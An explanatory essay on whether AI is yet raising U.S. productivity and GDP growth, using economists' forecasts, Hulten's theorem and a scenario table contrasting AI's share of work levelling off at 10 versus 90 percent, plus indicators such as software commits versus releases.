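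Productivity figures are too erratic for one quarter of 3.6 percent growth to establish a new trend. The two figures together imply that productivity grew at a rate of only 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. GDP was growing by about 1.5 percent a year when Epoch AI examined it earlier in 2026, with perhaps another 0.3 points missing because of how statisticians record chip sales. None of these growth rates is far from the historical norm.

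Economists' estimates of AI's contribution are mostly forecasts. Jones and Tonetti cite two for the decade from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and Aghion and Bunel expected 0.7. Over ten years, these gains would raise TFP by about 1 percent and 7 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to argue that the effect will stay modest even if AI keeps improving very quickly.

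In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all labor in mid-2026. If labor makes up 60 percent of costs and AI cuts the cost of that work by 26 to 36 percent, Hulten's theorem gives a total TFP gain so far of roughly 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Even if all of that gain had come in the past year, it would explain less than a fifth of the 2.1 percent rise in productivity. AI has had little visible effect on the national figures mainly because it still does a very small part of the nation's work, so those figures provide almost no evidence yet about σ.

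### Telling a small effect from an early one

A small effect today could stay small, or it could be the start of a steep rise, because the last tasks to be automated add the most. Suppose AI does 1 percent of all work by cost in each of two economies, and this share at first roughly doubles every year. It levels off at 10 percent in one economy and at 90 percent in the other. If σ is 0.5, machine work is unlimited and nobody changes jobs, automation adds the following to each year's growth.

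| Year | AI's share levels off at 10% | AI's share levels off at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 41% |

Output eventually rises by 11 percent in the first economy and tenfold in the second. In the first year, though, their growth rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the usual swings in quarterly productivity. By the fourth year the difference is 5.5 points, large enough for any statistical agency to detect. Machine work is limited in practice, so actual growth would be lower in both cases and the difference would take longer to appear.

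The share of work that AI does would distinguish the two economies sooner than growth would. Between the second and third years, that share rises by about half in the first economy but still nearly doubles in the second. Surveys of AI use at work could show the slowdown in the first economy before GDP does, if they measure how much work AI does and not just how many people have tried a chatbot.

When software developers had only autocomplete, commits rose by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, or about 0.3 percent more releases for each 1 percent rise in commits. With all the AI tools together, the figure is about 0.25 percent. If AI were removing the bottlenecks in review and launch, this ratio should be rising. So far it has fallen slightly, which favors the view that people still limit the final output. A rise over the next few generations of tools, along with heavier use of the new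 software, would be good evidence for the steeper curve.

If AI only gets cheaper at tasks it already does, and σ is below 1, computing's share of income should resume its decline. If AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly, the share should rise for years. A short rise would be only weak evidence of this, since the share also rose during the dot-com boom and then fell.

The most informative change would be faster productivity growth in work that AI does not yet do well, such as construction, nursing and manufacturing. Rapid growth only in software and office work would be consistent with a small final effect on the economy, because those activities would shrink as a share of spending, as farming did. A manufacturing productivity growth rate of 0.3 percent in one quarter is weak evidence because quarterly figures are noisy, but several years of slow growth there, while office productivity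 rose rapidly, would be strong evidence that the lagging tasks were still limiting economic growth.
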